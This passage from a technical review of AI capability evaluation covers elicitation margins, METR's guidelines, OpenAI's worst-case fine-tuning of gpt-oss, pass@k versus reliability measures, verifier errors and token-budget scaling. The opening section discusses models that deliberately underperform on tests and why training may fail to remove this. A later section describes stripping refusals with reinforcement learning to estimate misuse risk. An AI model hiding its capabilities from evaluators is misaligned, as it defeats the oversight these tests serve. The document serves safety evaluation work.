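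The second kind of stand-in is for a model that performs worse in tests than it would in use, perhaps deliberately. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on dangerous tasks to remove this behaviour, which works only under three conditions:

- A model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back lowers its reward in training.
- The training then removes the behaviour.

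Any of these can fail. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, where the training may not affect it. Human graders may also fail to recognise a poor effort, or the model may never try the strategy that would earn a reward. Other researchers have measured how well fine-tuning recovers abilities that a model has learned to hide.

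*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also considers a claim of adequate elicitation easier to justify for misuse. Evaluators may be able to justify it if they have better access than the attackers, for example to a version of the model without safety training. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and the paper sees no clear way to show that they have. The paper also requires that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If the model could cause the harm by another route, even perfect elicitation on the proxy task would not establish an upper limit on the risk.

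An upper bound of this kind rests on a comparison between testers and adversaries. The test score alone is still a lower bound.

### METR's guidelines for elicitation

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a moderate amount of further work could achieve without doing all of it. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools. They then improve its performance on a set of development tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and read the failed runs to sort the failures into three kinds.

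| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The model gives up with most of its token budget unspent | Fix the problem and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development tasks |
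| Tradeoff: a fix for this task may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or try a fix on the development tasks and count what remains as failure |

The testers can stop improving the model once they have fixed all the spurious failures they found and addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they consider their safety margin sufficient. METR recommends checking both claims later by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projection with the model's later performance.

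Counting a failed run as a success is itself a small projection, because the testers assume that their fix would have worked. They can also correct only the failures they notice. A new technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task, even if no pattern of failures had suggested it. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses because it had not yet used them for a full evaluation or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

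### How the margin changes the result

In an accompanying example protocol, METR (2024) says that if a developer's own team works for a month without finding large gains, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will find huge gains without a large effort. However, the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in the field may later make a difficult improvement easy. The protocol therefore adjusts the measured score before comparing it with a threshold.

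The score is a time horizon. METR sorts tasks into seven levels, from 0 to 6, by how long they take a person. Tasks at level L take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. The evaluator calculates the average success rate at each level and adds the seven rates to get a total s. The horizon in hours is

H = 4^s / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five lowest levels and on none at the top two. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

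METR's experiments with GPT-4 suggest two possible sizes for the adjustment. OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, and METR's later improvements added eight, a gain that was not statistically significant. The table adds each gain to the example model's success rate at the four levels where it succeeds only some of the time, with results capped at 100%.

| Gain added | Total s | Horizon |
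|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 1.7 hours |
| 8 points | 3.64 | 2.6 hours |
| 26 points | 4.12 | 5.0 hours |

If the threshold were three hours, the model would pass with the smaller margin and fail with the larger one. METR measured both margins on other tasks and does not recommend either. The smaller margin seems more suitable for a model that its developer has already trained to work as an agent. But both are far below the 66 points that Project Naptime's software added to GPT-4 Turbo's score on one kind of vulnerability.

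### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if someone later makes the model more dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore recommends that tests before such a release cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Before releasing the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI had its own researchers modify the larger one as an attacker might.

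Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computation, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. They then trained it further in two domains:

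- In biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including questions about errors in laboratory protocols.
- In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden string as the solution. The model could use a command line and a web browser.

In biology, they compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In cybersecurity, they compared them only with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both domains. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

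The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

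The cybersecurity training made little difference. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either domain, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

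Even this study used a projection. To estimate the effect of repeated attempts at the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate for one attempt and an α below 1 makes further attempts less useful. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. The formula assumes a ceiling of 100%, and its failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law. If the challenges have a hard-task tail like those in Brown and colleagues' experiments, the real number is probably higher. Wallace and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but a likely deterrent to attackers who want to stay unnoticed on live systems.

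### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so few attackers could have done better at the time. They say they may still have fallen short of the model's best performance because their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training.

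Many of the cybersecurity failures came from giving up too soon, misunderstanding the time limits on tools and making formatting errors, rather than mainly from gaps in security knowledge. Under METR's guidelines, testers would treat some of these failures as spurious and either fix them or credit the runs. Wallace and colleagues see them as general weaknesses that their extra training was unlikely to remove, because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. The failures did persist after the extra training, which is evidence against an easy fix, but a better scaffold might still have prevented some.

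If gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and o3 is below the threshold, gpt-oss must improve by at least the distance between o3 and the threshold to reach it. Nobody has expressed that distance in a unit that an evaluator could compare with later gains from elicitation. The comparison with other open-weight models is biased because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models as they did gpt-oss. They therefore underestimated the other models and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

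### What company policies ask for

Anthropic once had numerical rules for both the effort and the margin. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the original testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Version 2.0 replaced these rules with requirements that testers match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

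The same update lengthened the interval between Anthropic's full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the six-month interval and measured it in calendar time, because the company had no better way to estimate the effect of new elicitation methods. In a full assessment, testers had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If they could not show this, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

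Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't specify how much elicitation to do or set a numerical margin. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, so Anthropic has to reconsider an older model's risks even if it hasn't changed the model. External reviewers, where Anthropic uses them, must know how evaluations can mislead. These requirements give outsiders more opportunity to criticise weak testing, but outsiders still have no fixed standard for judging it.

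Barnett and Thiergart point out that the safety plans Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 all relied heavily on evaluations, and so implicitly assumed that a model is probably safe if testers cannot make it perform well. They propose a legal requirement that developers publish and justify such assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate, for review by outside experts. They say development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

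### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Redwood Research limits its argument to fixed conditions because a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". When elicitation methods improve, the developer can forecast the effect or repeat the tests. Repeating the tests can work while the weights are secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond if the model becomes more dangerous. Once the weights are released or stolen, the developer can still discover a problem by testing again but cannot recall the copies. For an open-weight model like gpt-oss, the original margin therefore has to cover every later improvement in elicitation.

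Even a careful testing standard can become too weak as models improve. In 2024, METR told testers to give each run a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour, and explained that agents generally did not make good use of much larger budgets. AISI has since found that scores on many benchmarks keep rising as the budget grows. This change is partly due to newer models, so it does not show how much more the 2024 models could have done with larger budgets. But a tester who stopped at METR's minimum today could miss much of what a current model can do.

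Better testing leaves less for the margin to cover, but evaluators still have to decide how large the margin should be. To do that, they need either an effort curve they are willing to extend or a record of how much other teams later raised the scores of models that had already passed a test.

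## Whether one success in many attempts counts as a capability

Before extending an effort curve, an evaluator has to decide which score to plot. If a model finds a working exploit in 1% of its attempts, it scores 1% when given a single attempt and 63% when at least one success in 100 attempts is enough. Researchers disagree about which score describes the model's capability, and the answer depends partly on whether anyone could identify a successful attempt.

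### Three scores for the same model

Pass@1 measures what a user gets from one attempt, and pass@k measures what they can get from k attempts if they can recognise a success. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced it for work that requires consistent results.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, and makes five attempts.

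| Measure | Calculation | Result | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.3 | 30% | An attacker with a single chance |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.7^5 | 83% | An attacker who can retry cheaply |
| pass^5 | 0.3^5 | 0.2% | A careful user who needs every run to work |

Many attackers fall between the first two cases because each failure might expose them. Suppose defenders catch 20% of failed attempts and then shut the attacker out. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt then has a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%, chance of ever succeeding. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is 5%, although pass@k would approach 100% as k grows.

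Two models with the same average pass@1 can differ in both pass@k and pass^k. *Beyond Pass@k* compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first model has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both. The formula pass^k = p^k, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives for independent runs of one task, therefore does not work when p is a success rate averaged over many tasks.

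In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 31% in all three (pass^3). If the model had the same chance of success on every task, a pass@3 of 54% would imply a pass^3 of about 1%. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and very unlikely to succeed on others. On the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. *SWE Atlas* treats pass@3 as a measure of capability and pass^3 as a measure of reliability.

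### The success has to be recognisable

Pass@k assumes that someone can find the correct answer among the k attempts. An attacker trying to break into a server can usually see whether an attempt worked, but a person following instructions for making a chemical may discover a mistake only after doing the work. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the loss from failing to pick out a correct answer as pass@k minus the success rate after selection.

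The loss can cancel most of the apparent gain from repeated attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used Brown and colleagues' records to compare pass@k with majority voting for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Pass@k reached 98%, while majority voting stayed near 43%.

Iyengar also derives a formula for a user who draws N answers, keeps those that a verifier accepts and submits one of them at random. Let p be the share of answers that are right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A single draw is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a right answer is then

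(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 100% as N grows. The product therefore approaches a/s but cannot exceed it.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier will accept on average 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones.

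| Answers drawn | At least one is right (pass@k) | The submitted answer is right | The submitted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

A verifier that rejects 99% of wrong answers works well on easier tasks. If the model is right 30% of the time, up to 98% of the answers the verifier accepts will be correct, but if the model is right 0.1% of the time, at most 9% will be. Most of the increase in pass@k at large k comes from hard tasks, where an imperfect verifier is least useful.

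The same errors can distort the evaluator's own curve. If a test suite accepts 1% of a model's wrong programs, a task the model cannot solve looks like one it solves 1% of the time. An evaluator who extends the curve will then predict that the model will eventually solve the task.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first argued that a verifier's mistakes limit what repeated attempts can achieve at any budget. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of hidden tests to check whether accepted programs were correct.

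A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs was wrong. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and further attempts went to the hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computation was free. Under that penalty, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. False acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which benefited from many more attempts when the penalty was small.

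Those experiments covered only coding, but Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They asked human experts to recheck answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Where the model needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong. The figure was 35% where the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came between the fifth and the eighth. Two language models that did the same rechecking found less than half as many errors as the experts at the hardest level.

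Iyengar's results for coding seem to contradict those of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests accepted, which was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model even though its mistakes are harder to catch, because it makes fewer of them. For example, if the weak model succeeded 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accepted every right program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

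### Whether better checking closes the gap

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

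*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for failing to select a correct program when a model also writes the tests. Across four benchmarks, the selection rule lost 4 to 8 percentage points by using the test results poorly. No rule based on those results could have recovered a further 5 to 19 points, because correct and incorrect programs behaved too similarly on the tests. More attempts do not recover either loss, but better tests could. Someone with a better verifier than the evaluator's could therefore exceed the selected score, up to pass@k.

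Forecasts also need to allow for this ceiling. Iyengar fitted a power law to the scores of answers selected from 32 attempts per task and extrapolated it to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated verifier that sometimes accepted wrong answers, the power law missed by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for a forecast that modelled the verifier's errors. With real programming tests, the second forecast's advantage shrank to 0.6 points, and for plain pass@k the power law was slightly more accurate. The pattern Brown and colleagues found therefore still holds for whether any attempt is correct, but an evaluator cannot assume it holds for the answer a user ends up with.

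### Lucky guesses at large k

A model can guess a correct answer even when the verifier is perfect. One set of probability problems in *Beyond Pass@k* had only 30 different answers across the whole test, so choosing among them at random would give a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. The untrained base model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts, but this is weak evidence that it can reason about probability.

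The paper proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts succeed, where the evaluator chooses the threshold τ. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) had introduced a related measure, G-Pass@k, and described ordinary pass@k as a model's potential performance.

Cover@τ also gives an exact account of what pass@k rewards. If G(τ) is the share of tasks with a success chance of at least τ, then

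pass@k = ∫ k·(1 − τ)^(k−1)·G(τ) dτ

with τ running from 0 to 1. When k is 1, all thresholds count equally. When k is 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds occasionally.

The choice of threshold can change which model looks best. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with GRPO, a standard method, scored 59.7% on pass@1, while one trained with a variant, KL-Cov, scored 58.6%. When a problem counted as solved only if at least 80% of attempts succeeded, the KL-Cov model led by 56.3% to 48.7%.

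A threshold of 80% suits a user who needs dependable answers, but it is a poor choice for most misuse tests. An attacker who can see when an exploit works may need it to work only once, and the threshold would discard a real 1% success rate along with the lucky guesses. Guessing is also much less of a concern for long programs, so one confirmed success in many attempts at such a task is good evidence of a capability that a patient attacker could use. For short-answer questions, an evaluator should first check how often guessing alone would succeed.

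Zhou recommends reporting the pass@k curve at several values of k, from 1 to 256, so that readers can see when training has raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256, but even the full curve doesn't show which successes were guesses and which were sound solutions.

### What a trustworthy best-of-k curve costs

A best-of-k curve shows how often the answer with the highest verifier score is right as k grows. Readers often choose a budget after seeing the whole curve. The best-looking point may be high only by luck, so the error margins have to hold for all budgets at once, not just for each one separately.

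Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many answers are needed to estimate a curve for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with budgets of 1 to 64 answers per question. One series of 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in total, is enough to draw an unbiased curve. A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 answers to guarantee that every point is accurate to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence.

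Much of that cost comes from drawing questions at random, so that the result depends on which questions happen to come up. On earlier data, this accounted for about three quarters of the variance at a budget of 64. The benchmark is a fixed list, however, so an evaluator can visit every question equally often and avoid that uncertainty. Their method does this in pairs of rounds:

1. The model produces two fresh series of answers to every question.
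2. The evaluator counts the questions on which the two selected answers differ in correctness. This measures the remaining noise without requiring an estimate of each question's difficulty.
3. The evaluator narrows the error margins accordingly and stops working on any budget whose margin is already small enough, which shortens later series.

With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the method needed an average of 79,133 answers, 41% of the fixed design's total, which cut the cost from $4.61 to $1.91. The saving was smaller on 185 stored sets of answers and scores, where the method typically used 74% as many answers as the most efficient alternative with the same guarantee. When Sarkar and Baichoo accepted margins twice as wide, it used more answers than the alternative on every set. The guarantee covers budgets only up to the largest one tested, so it does not support extending the curve past that point.

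As k rose from 1 to 64, pass@k rose from 73.6% to 96.0%. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest average probability raised the score only to 76.7%, and majority voting raised it to 78.7%. Some of the increase in pass@k may come from lucky guesses, since MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten options. An evaluator who reported only pass@64 would greatly overstate what someone without an answer key could get from this model.

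### How evaluators reported attempts in 2026

For cybersecurity, Anthropic has reported pass@1 averaged over repeated trials. According to *Cybench*, an online summary of results from its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. It made 10 attempts per puzzle with Mythos Preview and 30 with earlier models. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100%, so their pass@k could not be higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%. It could have solved 31 puzzles every time and the other four never, or solved every puzzle about nine times in ten. Its pass@30 would be 89% in the first case and practically 100% in the second.

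AISI reported an average pass rate of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks, but a count of successes for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model completed in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). The count gives a pass@1 of 20% and, with the standard estimator, a pass@5 of 78%. Both figures are uncertain, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

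*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives average success rates of 100% for simulated network attacks, 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% for evading detection. As with Claude Opus 4.5's 89%, readers cannot tell from the 52% how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

The coding and analysis benchmarks report repeated attempts more explicitly. *SWE Atlas* reports pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3, and *DMAIC-Bench* reports pass@3 and pass^3. Three attempts show whether a model is inconsistent but give little evidence of what it could do in 100. Evaluators could publish the number of attempts and successes for each task without further testing. Readers could then calculate all three measures up to the number of attempts made and judge how far to extend the curve.

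## Whether longer runs behave like more attempts

Ten separate attempts at a task each start from scratch, while a single run ten times as long can build on its earlier work but can also carry an early mistake to the end. The power law for independent attempts may therefore not hold for longer runs, and an evaluator who wants to extend a curve over run length needs separate evidence that it does.

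AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also allow 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. Those runs would solve 72% of the tasks if the model had a 5% chance on each task, but only 5% if it solved the same few every time. The score at 2 million tokens therefore does not show whether one long run or 25 short ones would solve more tasks.

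### Cyber tests with 50 million tokens

AISI carried out this study with Irregular and published it in March 2026. Each ran some of its private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in the agent's loop. Testers had usually set much lower limits because a larger budget rarely changed the result for earlier models, which soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so that the model could continue past the limit of its working memory.

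On AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from larger budgets, and their success rates leveled off at smaller budgets. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

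Individual runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. A full evaluation becomes expensive because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At very small budgets almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. This example uses invented success rates for one task and assumes that every run spends its whole budget.

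| Tokens per run | Chance of success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 200 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 50 million |
| 50 million | 40% | 125 million |

Here 10 million tokens is the most efficient of the three limits. Five runs of that length would have a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for one run of 50 million. But the most efficient limit is not always the most informative, since a limit of 10 million tokens would have missed the 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more.

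### Which curves flattened

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and reused AISI's data for the two cyber benchmarks.

The table shows how much the average score on the five main benchmarks rose when the budget exceeded what other evaluators typically use. Where typical budgets cover a range, the table uses the top of it. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

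| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
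| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

TerminalBench and HealthBench both gained little, but for different reasons. HealthBench barely changed even though its budget grew 625-fold. TerminalBench's budget grew by only about a third, and its gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to FrontierMath's.

By the researchers' threshold of one point per tenfold increase, scores flattened for all six models on HealthBench and for none on TerminalBench. On AISI's set of short cyber puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at the token limit, which was up to 100 million. The other two had flattened, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

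The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened earlier than those for the newer ones, although the test used only 12 problems.

The small gains on software tasks seem to conflict with a later AISI summary, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Different starting points explain much of the difference. Published tests on these benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where those limits would have applied. Their estimates ranged from 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They measured the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points from the top of these ranges, while AISI started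 near the bottom. The gains are still hard to compare because AISI does not state whether its 25% is a relative increase or percentage points.

An evaluator who starts from a generous published limit will therefore find little headroom on SWE-Bench Pro from longer runs of this kind. But many published tests have tighter limits. TerminalBench's time limits range from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes.

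### Several answers in one run

A long run can contain repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer.

This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Answers after the first raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to the share of tasks solved.

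On Humanity's Last Exam, the models needed 12 or 13 answers to reach 90% of the gain, and much of each run consisted of short attempts at the question, so longer runs there behave partly like more attempts. They also depend on someone recognising the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

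The software also ended a run when the model gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. Among runs with feedback that never fully solved the task, this rule ended 61% on TerminalBench and between 86% and nearly 100% on the other four benchmarks. Most of those runs stopped well before the token limit, so a higher limit would not have helped them. Their flat curves show that the models ran out of new answers under these conditions. A scaffold that pushed the models towards a different approach might have kept the curves rising. Many more of the unsolved runs used all their tokens on TerminalBench, which was also the only benchmark where every model was still improving.

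### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher score at a given budget can have three causes, which McFadyen and colleagues measure separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Here the measures compare older and newer models, so the results don't estimate any one model's headroom. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks compared, were more reliable on five, and were more efficient on four. The comparison left out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

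The results bear on whether an evaluator can reuse an older model's curve to extend a newer one's. If newer models only became more efficient, the evaluator could shift the old curve to the left, as in the model families that Brown and colleagues tested. But a new model that can also solve tasks the old one could not solve at all gains points at large budgets, which changes the curve's shape. Progress is also uneven, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

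### How separate tasks add up to a straight line

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the steady gains per doubling by looking at individual tasks. They found that the number of tokens a model uses before it solves a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The curve for a single task is therefore S-shaped, staying near zero until the budget approaches what the task requires and then rising quickly.

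Independent attempts produce a much more gradual curve. If each attempt has a small, fixed chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% always takes about 22 times as many attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues describe progress within a long run as a random walk, in which steps vary in size and can move the model closer to a solution or further from it.

A simpler process shows why the range can be narrow. Suppose a run has to complete 25 stages in sequence, and the number of tokens each stage takes is as unpredictable as the number of independent attempts needed for one success. Long and short stages partly cancel out, so raising the chance of finishing from 10% to 90% takes only about 1.7 times as many tokens.

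Many such curves can add up to a straight line. Take three tasks, with a chance of success at budget t of

1 / (1 + (m/t)²)

where m is the budget that gives a 50% chance. Let m be 100,000 tokens for task A, 1 million for task B and 10 million for task C.

| Token budget | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| 316,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 33.4% |
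| 1 million | 99.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.16 million | 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 66.6% |
| 10 million | 100.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% |
| 31.6 million | 100.0% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| 100 million | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

From 100,000 to 10 million tokens, the average rises almost exactly in a straight line, by 33 points per tenfold increase, although no single task follows that line. The line then bends because the test contains no task longer than these three. A fourth task centred on 100 million tokens would have extended it. The slope depends on how closely the tasks are spaced, so an evaluator who extends the line assumes that the test contains longer tasks at the same spacing and that the model can solve them.

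### What runs of 1 million tokens can predict

The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues discuss consists of five runs at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, which could use almost 27 billion tokens in total. They found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. However, newer models also solved new tasks, which were hard to predict from limited data and older models.

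The three-task example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a newer model needs half as many tokens for task B. Its chance of success at 1 million tokens is then 80% instead of 50%. In 20 runs, an evaluator should see about 16 successes instead of 10, which is usually enough to notice the improvement.

At 1 million tokens, the model has a 1% chance of solving Task C in each run, so there is an 82% chance that all 20 runs fail. If they do, the evaluator can't tell whether the task needs 10 million tokens or is one the model can't solve.

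Short independent attempts would provide more evidence than truncated long runs. If 10 million tokens of short attempts gave a 50% chance of success, then 20 batches of 1 million tokens would contain at least one success 75% of the time. Twenty truncated runs at task C contain one only 18% of the time. Forecasting from runs with small token budgets is therefore harder for serial effort than for parallel effort, and Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the length of their runs.

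### Longer tasks need larger budgets

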